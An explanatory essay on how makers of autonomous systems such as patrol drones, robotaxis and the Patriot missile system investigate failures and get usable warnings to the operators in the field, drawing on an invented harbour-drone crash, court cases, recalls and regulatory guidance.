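# Getting failure findings from the makers of autonomous systems to the people who operate them

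## What has to happen between a failure and a warning

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them with little or no moment-to-moment human control. Examples include patrol drones, driverless taxis, some medical devices and AI models that carry out tasks on a computer. When one of these systems fails in use, the company that made it is usually best placed to work out why, because it has the source code, the test records and often the only tools that can read the logs. The people who must use the system again the next day have none of these. They hear what the maker learned only if people in different organisations complete a series of separate steps.

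The vendor makes the system or supplies its software. The buyer may be a defence ministry, an airline, a hospital or a port. The frontline operator uses or supervises the system in the field and is the first to bear the consequences when it goes wrong. A regulator, such as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for cars, oversees them. Armed forces also have a program office, which manages the system's purchase and upkeep and sits between the vendor and the units that use it.

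Before a failure can lead to a safer next flight, someone has to record what happened, get the evidence to the vendor, find the cause, decide that others must know, and write and deliver a notice. Then the operator has to act on it, and someone has to check that it worked.

### One drone over a harbour

In an invented case, a port authority owns thirty patrol drones. One night, while an officer is supervising one of them, the drone loses satellite positioning and falls back on a downward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. It then crosses a basin of flat, dark water. The officer's screen shows the drone on its route, but it is actually about seventy metres to one side, where it hits a crane cable and falls into the dock. The crash injures nobody.

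The officer has to write this down soon. No log records that the water was glassy or that the map on the screen looked normal. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a paper by hospital researchers on medical errors, notes that first-hand witnesses can describe the conditions before an incident as nobody else can, and that they may quickly forget such details. The vendor or a military service usually writes the mishap report that records a crash.

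Next, the report and the flight log have to reach the maker, and this can fail even when nobody hides anything. *Closing the Loop* (Olsen, Hillion and Smith, 2026) found that small-drone operators in the US Army's 173rd Airborne Brigade had no structured channel to the makers. Nobody analysed the flight logs, although these were among the data the makers most needed. Complaints sent up the chain of command often arrived described as training problems. The study covers one brigade, and one of the three researchers commanded a company in it, so it is better evidence of how this step fails than of how often.

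In the harbour case, the port's maintenance contractor might return the wreck as a warranty claim without the log. A contract may well have a procedure for a nonconformance, where the delivered item doesn't meet the contract or specification. But this drone may meet its specification exactly, if the specification doesn't cover calm water.

If the log does arrive, the vendor can begin a failure analysis, the investigation that establishes how and why the system failed and under what conditions it will fail again. A drone of this kind works out its motion by following features on the ground from one camera frame to the next. JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* explains that NASA's Ingenuity helicopter navigated the same way on Mars, by tracking the relative motion of rocks, boulders and ridges. Calm water offers few such features, and ripples and reflections move. Without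 usable features, the drone has only the inertial sensor, and its software must add up accelerations to get speed and then add up speeds to get position. A small constant error in measured acceleration therefore causes a position error that grows with the square of time. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position out by ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after one minute and by 72 metres after two. *Not Losing Your Way* (2026), a paper on drones that inspect tunnels and tanks, gives the general rule that navigation by camera and inertial sensor cannot guarantee a reliable position through a long spell without usable visual features.

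The vendor's engineers may suspect all this within a week but need months to prove it. Somebody must decide whether to tell operators before then. Accusations that a vendor withheld failures, such as those over the V-BAT military drone, concern this decision. A finding is any conclusion of the analysis, even a provisional one, that could change how an operator uses the system. A vendor that is not yet sure can still issue an interim limit, which temporarily restricts use before the cause is known or the fix is ready. Here it might be one sentence prohibiting flights over open water without satellite positioning.

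That line goes into a safety notice, a message that warns users of a hazard and tells them what to do about it. The vendor emails the notice to the address on the contract, which belongs to the port's purchasing department. The officer works nights and has never met anyone from purchasing.

Even a warning that reaches the pilot may be too vague to use. In October 2024 a pilot was surveying the Thames with a DJI M300 drone, flying about a metre above the water. After the pilot paused the mission to avoid a pier, the drone lost height and fell in. Investigators did not determine the cause, but *Vision Systems*, a review by the British safety-reporting programme CHIRP, points to the downward sensors. DJI's manual had a warning that the vision system may not work properly over water, but CHIRP's board found the manual "a little confusing" about how reflective a surface could be. Sony's *Flight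 environment*, a page of guidance for the company's own drone, also tells users not to fly low over water. General cautions like these leave the pilot to guess how low is too low and what the trouble will look like on the screen, details that a good failure analysis can supply.

Then the officer has to change the route, or take manual control when the satellite signal is lost, and somebody has to find out whether this happened. A recall is a formal correction or removal of a defective product, and may be only a software update. Recalls are usually measured by their completion rate, which is the share of affected systems on which the vendor or owner has carried out the correction. A high rate does not prove that the correction worked. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA is asking whether an update to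 Waymo's robotaxis failed to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

*Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) surveyed 303 Dutch safety professionals about a similar process inside single organisations, which do not have to pass the lesson to another company as a vendor does. Of these professionals, 65% thought their organisation investigated incidents well, 60% said the same of planning remedies, 51% of carrying them out and 38% of evaluating them. Multiplied together, the four shares come to under 8%, and the researchers conclude that organisations use less than a tenth of what they could learn. That estimate is probably too low, because the multiplication treats the stages as independent. The survey's own statistics suggest that people who rated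 one step well tended to rate the others well too, so the share of organisations that do all four well could be anything up to 38%. A more useful finding is that respondents most often named evaluation (20%) and reporting (19%), the last and first stages of the process, as the worst bottleneck.

### What autonomy changes

A cracked brake disc is still cracked when the car reaches the garage, but the harbour drone might pass every bench test once dried out and repaired, because its failure required flat water and a missing satellite signal as well as the software. Surroundings also appear to have mattered in Ingenuity's last flight, on 18 January 2024. Engineers had designed the helicopter's navigation system for flat, pebbly ground, and it worked for years, but this flight was over smooth sand ripples. About 20 seconds after take-off, the software could no longer find enough features to track,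 and the helicopter probably landed with too much sideways speed. All four rotor blades snapped. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), published almost eleven months later, still gives this only as the most likely of several scenarios. Operators need to know about the surroundings as much as the fault, and they may have to act on an explanation that is only the most likely one.

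The port's other twenty-nine drones run the same software, so they all have the same weakness. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix struck a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same truck. Waymo explains in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that its software had wrongly predicted how the towed truck would move. Two human drivers might have made different mistakes. When units share a fault, one failure shows that the others can fail the same way, and the whole fleet is exposed for every hour that a warning is delayed.

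Operators also have to judge from minute to minute how far to rely on the machine, and poor warnings make them worse at it. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a medical treatment machine that kept halting with poorly explained error messages. Its operators got used to restarting it dozens or even hundreds of times a day, and one kept restarting it during a real malfunction and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. The operators needed a way to tell dangerous halts from routine ones, which more messages would not have given them.

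Better information seems to help. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports user studies with 225 people in three domains. Telling participants how a model performed on particular groups of cases helped them correct its failures and rely on it where it was more accurate. "Position unreliable over calm water" is a description of that kind.

### Why a fix does not replace a warning

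Many vendors can now repair a fault with an over-the-air update, a software change sent remotely to fielded systems, but they still have reason to notify operators. The best-documented example predates such updates. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an inquiry by the audit office of the US Congress, attributes the failure to the way the system's computer converted time, which lost precision the longer the system ran. As the error grew, the predicted window in which the radar searched gradually shifted away from the target.

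The Army had known of the problem for two weeks. On 11 February its Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. US commanders had declined to use data recorders on their own batteries because they feared an unexpected shutdown. The shift grew by 2.5 percentage points an hour, so after about twenty hours it would reach 50%, at which point the system could no longer track a Scud. GAO found that Army officials did not make this calculation. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February.

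They also sent a warning, on 21 February, but it referred to "very long run times" without specifying how long that was. Officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to cause a problem. The battery at Dhahran had been on for over 100 hours when the Scud came, and the corrected software arrived the next day. Switching the system off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. Regular restarts would not have guaranteed an interception, but they would have removed the reason the battery never engaged. To know that a restart was overdue, the crew only needed to be told how many hours the system could run before it needed one.

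Waymo's Phoenix collisions are the best case for the opposite view. The company began updating its cars nine days after the crashes and finished in just over a month, and the cars had no drivers to warn. Where the vendor runs the fleet and no human supervises from inside the car, a quick fix achieves most of what a warning would. Even then, the vendor may need to limit the risk until a fix is ready. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a recall in November 2026 over cars that entered closed freeway lanes. The recall appears to cover all 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had no finished remedy, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime, which it could do without persuading any operators.

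The harbour officer, by contrast, still needs information after the fix arrives. Suppose the update makes the drone climb and hover whenever its camera has too little to track. This is safer, but if nobody has told her about it, she may think the aircraft is leaving its route because of a new fault and try to override it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of surprise in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using a game. Paid online workers sorted 150 objects with the help of an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so a player who accepted everything would on average earn nothing. Players could gain only by learning which objects the AI got wrong. Halfway through, the researchers swapped in a version that was right 85% of the time. Players did better with the new version if it added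 no new errors, but if it made errors on objects that the old version had handled correctly, they did worse than they would have done with no update.

The experiment shows that a more accurate system can leave its user worse off when her understanding of where it fails is out of date. But it used a sorting game, which is very different from operating a system in a harbour at night, and it compared kinds of update without testing whether a notice would have prevented the loss.

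### Regulator, buyer, operator

A failure notification can go to at least three kinds of recipient, who can do quite different things with it, though rules about failures tend to treat notification as a single act. A regulator can issue binding orders, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did when it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. A buyer can ground its fleet, change its training or demand a repair. The person at the controls can only change how she flies, but she is the only one of the three who can steer the drone away from a crane during a flight.

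Many of the newer duties on AI require reports to the regulator. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting serious incidents under the EU AI Act, and fifteen days for reporting critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The EU definition covers only incidents that have already caused harm, so it would exclude a drone that strayed over the harbour and came home undamaged, although its log would contain the same warning.

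Other duties only require telling the buyer. Under the US defence clause, contractors have 72 hours to report certain safety defects to contracting officers. EU law defines a deployer as the organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, which in a hospital will generally mean the hospital rather than the nurse.

Recalls developed around private cars, where the difference between owner and operator matters less. Waymo notes that a recall typically informs a vehicle's owner of a required repair, and the owner of a family car is usually the person who drives it. Because the port owns the drones that the officer flies, the vendor could meet all its duties on time and she could still send the next drone over the same basin without knowing about the failure. We should therefore check whether each rule, contract and voluntary promise gets the finding only as far as the regulator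 or the buyer, and if so, whether anything else brings it to the person at the controls.

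## Finding out why an autonomous system failed

Nobody can warn the harbour officer about calm water until somebody has worked out that it caused the failure. The evidence needed for this may not survive for long.

### From the wreck to the cause

Investigators first keep the evidence from changing. They photograph the wreck, note the software version and settings, and copy the drone's memory before anyone switches it on, because the computer may overwrite old records or install an update when it starts. They also collect what the memory lacks, such as the ground station's recording and the officer's account.

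Next, investigators rebuild the timeline. The drone and the ground station each have a clock, and if one runs two seconds ahead of the other, an officer who responded to an alarm can appear to have acted before it sounded. Investigators align the clocks using an event that both devices recorded, such as the take-off command. In the harbour case, they might find that the satellite signal disappeared at 02:14:10, that the camera had too little to track from 02:14:25, that the drone hit the cable at 02:16:25, and that no alert ever appeared on the screen.

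Engineers can then feed the recorded camera frames and sensor readings back into the same version of the software and see whether it produces the same wrong position. Because the recording is fixed, this replay can't show what the camera would have seen if a software change had made the drone turn. The engineers need a simulator for that, which generates new images as the simulated drone moves, but dark water with shifting reflections is hard to imitate well. If the drone discarded its images to save space, the engineers can't do the replay.

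Finding the cause therefore requires test flights. The team might fly a drone at a safe height above an empty basin, over both calm and choppy water, with and without satellite positioning. If the drone drifts only when the water is calm and the satellite signal is missing, the drift requires both conditions, so an interim limit on either one would prevent the crash.

Some faults appear only now and then, which makes it hard to prove that a fix has worked. If a fault still affects one flight in ten after the update, the team has a 4% chance of seeing thirty clean flights in a row (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). To rule out a fault that affects one flight in a hundred with 95% confidence, they would need about 300 clean flights under the conditions in which the fault can occur.

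A crash can also have several causes at once, and different causes can look alike from outside.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The part fails again on the bench, or its readings went wrong before the trouble began | Damage from the crash itself |
| Learned perception (software trained on examples to interpret sensor data) | A replay of sound sensor data gives the same wrong interpretation | A dirty lens |
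| Planning software | The system interpreted its surroundings correctly and still chose an unsafe path | A wrong map |
| Links between components | Each part met its own specification, but messages between them arrived late, garbled or not at all | A fault in whichever part stopped first |
| Operator action | The control log contains the input, and the operator had the information to choose otherwise | A sensible response to a misleading screen |
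| Enemy jamming | Radio noise rose before navigation failed, and other receivers nearby lost the signal too | A loose antenna |

Finally, the engineers have to state how sure they are of each conclusion. They may be nearly certain that the drone lost visual tracking and fairly sure that calm water was the reason, but have little idea whether wet tarmac would have the same effect. A single line headed "probable cause" leaves out that last uncertainty, which an officer at another port would most want to know about.

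### FRACAS

Defence and aerospace companies organise this work through a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Every failure, in testing or in service, gets its own record. Someone confirms that the failure happened, an analyst establishes the cause, and a review board agrees on a correction and assigns someone to make it. The record stays open until tests or later service show that the correction worked.

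The routine is most valuable when records accumulate. A drone that drifts over a dock looks like a fluke until there are similar records from three ports that all include water nearby. That pattern is visible only if somebody wrote down the surroundings each time.

Autonomous systems make the confirmation stage difficult. The repaired harbour drone passes its bench test, and a technician closes the record as "could not duplicate". FRACAS also tracks only the correction of the product, so a vendor can close a record when new software passes its tests without having told any operators, unless its own rules require it to notify users first.

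### Who can read the log

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, shows how much finding the cause of a failure depends on who holds the data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system when he drove his Model S through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

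*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) recounts the search for a Tesla car's record of its crash. The car's computer had saved the record in a file that Tesla calls a snapshot and sent it to the company. The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data from May 2023. By Tesla's account, its staff looked under the two identifiers it uses to index snapshots, found camera video and diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot, along with evidence that it had reached Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data from the start.

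Thadani and Siddiqui also report, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, that the car's own copy of the data was nearly lost. After the upload, the car automatically marked that copy for deletion. About two months later, a Tesla technician examined the computers for the police and told the investigator that the data were corrupted. In 2024, Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker working for the plaintiffs objected that this could destroy the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead and found the key data within minutes.

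The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to delete it. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom called the failure negligent but found too little evidence that it was deliberate, and she ordered Tesla to pay the resulting costs. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the trial judge punished "willful" violations, which contradicts her order. The word seems to come from another wrongful-death case, also covered by Electrek, in which a court sanctioned Tesla over withheld documents.

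In a video made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second, so at a steady speed these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video showed McGee had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car never warned him that the road was ending. Both readings fit the data, which show what the car detected and when, but not what it should have done.

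In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and in July three states and several business groups filed briefs supporting it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as still pending in August 2026.

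Tesla received the snapshot within moments, but five and a half years passed before anyone outside the company could study it. The plaintiffs needed a lawsuit, a police force that had kept the parts, and a specialist who could read them. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. US regulators require makers of automated cars to file crash reports, which give outsiders some facts but do not replace the log. When a vendor writes the mishap report itself, the buyer may get only an edited version.

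A buyer can settle much of this in the contract, before a crash. Data rights are the buyer's permissions to use, copy and pass on technical data and software. Under US defence rules, these rights depend largely on who paid for the development. The government gets broad rights in what it funded and narrower ones in what a company developed at its own expense. Commercial software usually comes with the vendor's standard licence. But permission to use data is of little use unless the vendor is obliged to hand the data over. The port would want raw logs, the means to decode them, a minimum period for which the vendor must keep them, and permission to show them to an outside investigator.

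Vendors have some good reasons to resist sharing logs, which can reveal how their software works and, in a weapon, how to defeat it. Having an independent laboratory bound by confidentiality examine the logs could address much of that concern.

### Logs that nobody asks for

Access to data does not help if nobody looks at it, and Olsen and colleagues found that flight logs were going unread in the 173rd Airborne Brigade. They were Harvard master's students working on a project for the brigade. They visited its base in Vicenza, Italy, and drew on more than 35 hours of interviews and discussions between October 2025 and March 2026, with people ranging from junior drone pilots to managers at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. They warn that tension between Harvard and the Pentagon may have made some soldiers less willing to talk. Olsen also runs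 a company that makes planning software for front-line units, so he may have a commercial interest in closer contact between soldiers and start-ups.

Operators told the researchers that the Skydio X10D, a reconnaissance drone, lost its connection at less than two kilometres and that its controller took ten minutes to start. One operator said nobody had ever asked for his feedback on either problem. Besides the logs, the makers wanted flight paths and screenshots from the moment of failure. The drone and its controller come from different companies, whose software updates have to match but follow different schedules. The brigade relied on one retired warrant officer, now a contractor, to sort out the mismatches through former colleagues at both firms.

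A unit's own deficiency report, its formal complaint about faulty equipment, is valuable because it does not depend on the vendor's version of events. But it has to describe the problem, and Olsen and colleagues found that soldiers tend to propose a fix instead. An engineer can learn much more from "lost video at 1,800 metres, behind trees, in rain" than from "needs a bigger antenna".

I expect more direct contact between units and vendors would help, but feedback from a single unit can mislead vendors. In the study, former Defense Innovation Unit officials described programmes that treated the opinion of six soldiers from one unit as the whole Army's opinion of a product. Vendors acted on this feedback, and some discovered months later that it was one group's preference. The study's model of a better system is Ukraine's Brave1 Market, which connects makers with frontline units and turns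 feedback into an updated product in two to four weeks. That figure measures how fast makers change their products, not whether they diagnosed the problem correctly.

### Causes on someone's word

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) attributes both accidents to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

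That explanation comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge. The Navy and the two boatbuilders, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. Two other people told Reuters that the Defense Innovation Unit had since paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The pause is weak evidence about the cause, and L3Harris stands behind its product. If the fault did lie in the link between two companies' systems, investigators may need both the software supplier's log, to check whether the software sent a command, and the boatbuilder's log, to check whether the boat received it.

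There is a better source for the April 2026 crash of the YFQ-42 Dark Merlin, a prototype combat drone for the US Air Force. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, David Alexander, who heads the General Atomics company that makes the aircraft, traces the crash to a new autopilot developed for this prototype. He gave his name and admitted a fault in his own product, which makes the account more believable, though it is still the vendor's. If the autopilot is new to this aircraft, the company's older drones probably do not share the fault. A pilot would still need to know which manoeuvres or conditions trigger the fault.

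Accounts of Anduril's drones in Ukraine conflict more openly. The American company sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones there early in the war. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites four people familiar with the matter who said the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. One person with direct knowledge said Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and satellite jamming could disrupt flight plans.

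Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming from the start of the war. She said the company's teams work beside users every day, gather their feedback and send out software updates in real time. An improved model, the Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023 and, she said, "proved that the lessons learned earlier in the year were addressed". Both accounts could be true, since a company can have engineers beside some units while others struggle. The soldiers' complaints also reached Reuters second-hand. Comparing dated problem reports with dated software changes, and with loss rates before and after those changes, would show how well the process worked. Neither side has published these records, and Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing secrecy laws.

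The record of Altius, Anduril's winged drone, has a similar gap. Two Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in Florida in November 2025, one after nosediving 8,000 feet. Prior called the failures Reuters had documented "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but gave no results for those flights. Flight hours are weak evidence of reliability without the number of failures. Britain's Defence Ministry, which arranged a delivery of Altius drones to Ukraine, says the Ukrainian Navy is satisfied with them. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), a set of machine-written summaries of press coverage, includes reports that Ukrainian forces stopped using Anduril drones. The two claims may concern different models or units, and they do not settle how well Altius performs in combat.

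### When "operator error" ends the analysis

Drone complaints in the 173rd ended up being treated as training problems, and contracts can also encourage vendors to blame operators. Reliability agreements often count only some failures against the vendor, and they usually exclude operator mistakes. This gives a vendor that analyses its own systems' failures a financial reason to find the operator at fault.

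Sometimes the operator was at fault, and one such error is unusually well documented. According to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver, McGee, told the police that he had dropped his phone and looked down, and that he would otherwise have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet. At his speed, he would have covered that distance in eleven seconds. Tesla adds that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

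Even so, the jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have restricted where Autopilot could operate, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) answers that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of that year would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane could cause false stops and rear-end collisions.

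The courts, not engineers, have to decide who pays. An engineer can accept that McGee made a serious mistake without ending the analysis at "driver error", and ask which of those features would have prevented the deaths and how many false stops it would have caused.

To justify the verdict, an analyst should be able to show that the system behaved as the vendor had told operators it would, that the operator had the necessary training, and that the screen or an alarm gave enough information in time to act. Safety investigators also use a substitution test, in which they ask whether other people with the same training would have done the same thing. A simulator can help answer this. If nine officers out of ten avoid the crane without knowing what is coming, the actions of the officer who hit it explain much of the crash. If most of them hit it, retraining that one officer will not prevent the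 next crash.

An investigator of the harbour crash could truthfully write that the officer failed to take manual control, but nothing on her screen had given her a reason to.

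## Deciding when to warn operators and what to tell them

A week after the harbour crash, the vendor's engineers suspect that calm water caused the drift, but they need another thirty days of test flights to be sure. Meanwhile, other customers are flying with the same software. Whether to warn them now depends mainly on how often the fault appears, how much harm it does and how burdensome a precaution would be. The vendor can estimate all of these before it is certain of the cause.

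### What a thirty-day wait costs

Suppose customers own 120 of these drones, each drone flies two sorties a day, and the fault appears once in 2,000 sorties. In thirty days the fleet flies 120 × 2 × 30 = 7,200 sorties, so the vendor should expect 7,200 ÷ 2,000 = 3.6 more failures while it waits. The chance of no failures in that time is about 3% (e⁻³·⁶).

The failure rate is the least certain of these numbers. If the vendor based it on one crash in 2,000 sorties, a 95% confidence interval for the month's expected failures runs from about 0.1 to 20. That crash may well have been a fluke, but it is also consistent with a fault that will destroy a sixth of the fleet by the time the tests end.

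Precautions also cost money. Suppose a crash costs $50,000, a cancelled sortie costs the customer $100, and a ban on crossing open water without satellite positioning would cancel 5% of sorties, or 360 over the month. The ban then costs 360 × $100 = $36,000. If the vendor is right about the cause and the ban prevents 80% of the 3.6 expected failures, it saves 0.8 × 3.6 × $50,000 = $144,000. The ban is therefore worth its cost if the vendor has more than a 25% chance of being right.

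Grounding the whole fleet would cost $720,000 and save at most $180,000. The fault appears once in 2,000 sorties, so grounding saves money only if a failure costs more than the value of 2,000 sorties, or $200,000. A drone that falls into a dock costs less than that, but one that falls on people queuing for a ferry could cost more.

Drug safety offers a rough figure for how often provisional findings hold up. HCPLive, a medical news site, reports on 603 potential safety signals that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, and 78% of those had led to regulatory action, most often a change to the drug's label. Even if none of the unresolved signals led to action, 53% of all the signals would have. But a label change doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm, and an engineer's first guess about why a drone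 failed may be much less reliable than a signal that a regulator has chosen to publish.

FDA's *Public Notification of Emerging Postmarket Medical Device Signals ("Emerging Signals")* (2016) is non-binding guidance on when to warn the public about a device before reaching a definitive conclusion. FDA staff are to "strongly consider" a warning when information points to a new causal link between a device and a harm, the evidence is strong enough, and the information could change how doctors treat patients or significantly alter the device's known balance of benefit and risk. They also weigh how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people use the device, what the alternatives are, and how long the full assessment will take.

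When the agency published the draft, a critic quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, called the plan "regulatory shots in the dark". In the final version, the agency answered part of the complaint by excluding unconfirmed or unreliable information. It also acknowledged that a warning without context may frighten patients into giving up a device that helps them. Warnings about drones carry the same risk, since an army unit that stops trusting its reconnaissance drone may send a soldier to look instead.

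FDA staff aim to decide within thirty days whether a new signal needs a public notice. If they decide against one, they are to reconsider within thirty days of receiving substantial new information. A drone vendor could benefit from copying the second rule, because otherwise a decision to wait tends to stand until somebody reopens it. But thirty days is too long for the first decision in a fleet in which a failure is expected every eight days.

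The FDA has since tried to warn the public sooner. According to the FDA's *What is an Early Alert?*, the agency began a pilot in November 2024 in which it told the public about potentially high-risk corrections and removals before deciding whether they were formally recalls. It extended this to all medical devices in September 2025. Periop Leader (2025), a trade publication, counts 17 alerts in the pilot, most of them issued 7 to 11 days after the company had written to its customers; notices outside the pilot took months.

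### Choosing a response

A vendor that decides to warn operators has several options short of grounding the fleet, listed here roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | In the harbour | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | "One drone drifted 70 metres over calm water. We are investigating." | It costs no flights, can go out the same day, and may prompt other customers to report similar events | Each officer has to work out what to do |
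| Interim limit | No flights over open water without satellite positioning | It can prevent the failure before anyone understands the mechanism | Customers lose some flights, and the limit may stay in force after the reason has gone |
| Workaround | If the satellite signal drops over water, climb above the cranes and fly back by eye | The drone stays in use | The officer has to remember it at a busy moment |
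| Update | New software that detects the loss of visual tracking | It can remove the fault without relying on anyone's memory | It takes time to build and test, and may bring new faults |
| Grounding | No flights at all | It works even when nobody knows what triggers the fault | Customers lose everything the drone did for them, and the substitute may be more dangerous |

Whether a vendor should inform operators, limit flights or ground the aircraft depends largely on how much it knows about what triggers the failure. If every failure so far happened over water, a limit on flights over water gives most of the protection of a grounding with much less disruption. If the vendor has two unexplained crashes with nothing in common, it can't write a sensible limit and has to choose between informing operators and grounding the aircraft.

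The vendor can also use these responses in sequence. It might send information on the first day, impose a limit by the end of the week, issue an update two months later, and lift the limit once the update has been shown to work. An update is seldom the quickest way to protect people, and in learned software it may cause new failures. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* cites interviews in which developers who fixed one problem in a model often found that it began to fail in unrelated ways. Telling users about the known weakness lets them work around it while the developers try again.

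### What a usable notice contains

The officer may have a minute to read the notice at the start of a night shift. In that time she has to find out whether it concerns the drone in front of her and what she should do differently tonight. For that she needs:

- the affected models and software versions, and where the controller displays the version number;
- the conditions that trigger the failure, with numbers, such as "more than 30 seconds over calm water without satellite positioning";
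- what the failure looks like from the controls, including the possibility that everything looks normal;
- what to do now, both before a flight and if the failure starts during one;
- how sure the vendor is, and the date by which it will say more.

Numbers matter most in the part of a warning that describes the conditions. An officer warned only that "Position may be unreliable over water" is in the same situation as the DJI pilot on the Thames. If the warning reads "The position on your screen may be wrong by 20 metres after one minute and 70 metres after two", she knows how long she has and how far to stay from the cranes.

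The experiments in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration* suggest why a warning needs the instruction as well. Participants classified hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. Some worked alone, some saw suggestions from a simulated AI, and some also saw a note whenever an item belonged to a group the AI did badly on. With two similar kinds of woodpecker, people who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse than people who worked alone. The notes removed that harm, because participants who knew the AI was unreliable could look for themselves. The notes did not help people judge the kinds of hotel review that the AI often got wrong. The researchers think participants learned that the AI was probably mistaken but still couldn't tell whether the review was fake. An officer who knows her map is wrong but has no other way to find her position has the same problem.

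Overall, participants with both the AI and the notes were significantly more accurate than those working alone in two of the three tasks. They did not significantly outperform those who had the AI without the notes in any task, but with about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The notes also did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI or wanted to use it again, which is mildly reassuring for vendors who fear that admitting a weakness will put customers off.

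Each update to a warning notice should restate the hazard and the current instruction, even if only the expected date of the fix has changed. In *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators*, Ren, Baruffini and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 notices from 20 countries. They initially had to class 50 of the 124 problem entries as "no apparent event" because the notices were updates on earlier reports. When they looked again, they found that about a third of the underlying problems were electrical and another third concerned software. A doctor who had missed the first notice could have mistaken such an update for paperwork.

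### Rewriting the Patriot warning

The warning sent to Patriot operators before the Dhahran attack of February 1991 did not say how many hours a battery could safely run without a restart. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second since it was switched on. To predict where a missile would be next, it had to convert that count into seconds, but one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer cut the value off at 24 bits, which added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. That error is harmless over a few hours.

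The system's designers had expected it to run for only a few hours in one place before moving, mostly against aircraft. In Saudi Arabia the batteries generally stayed put and kept running, and their targets flew at about five times the speed of sound. GAO calculated that the radar's search window was 55 metres off centre after eight hours and 137 metres off after twenty, far enough for the incoming missile to fall outside it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million clock ticks. Its clock was wrong by a third of a second, so the radar searched for the Scud 687 metres from the correct position.

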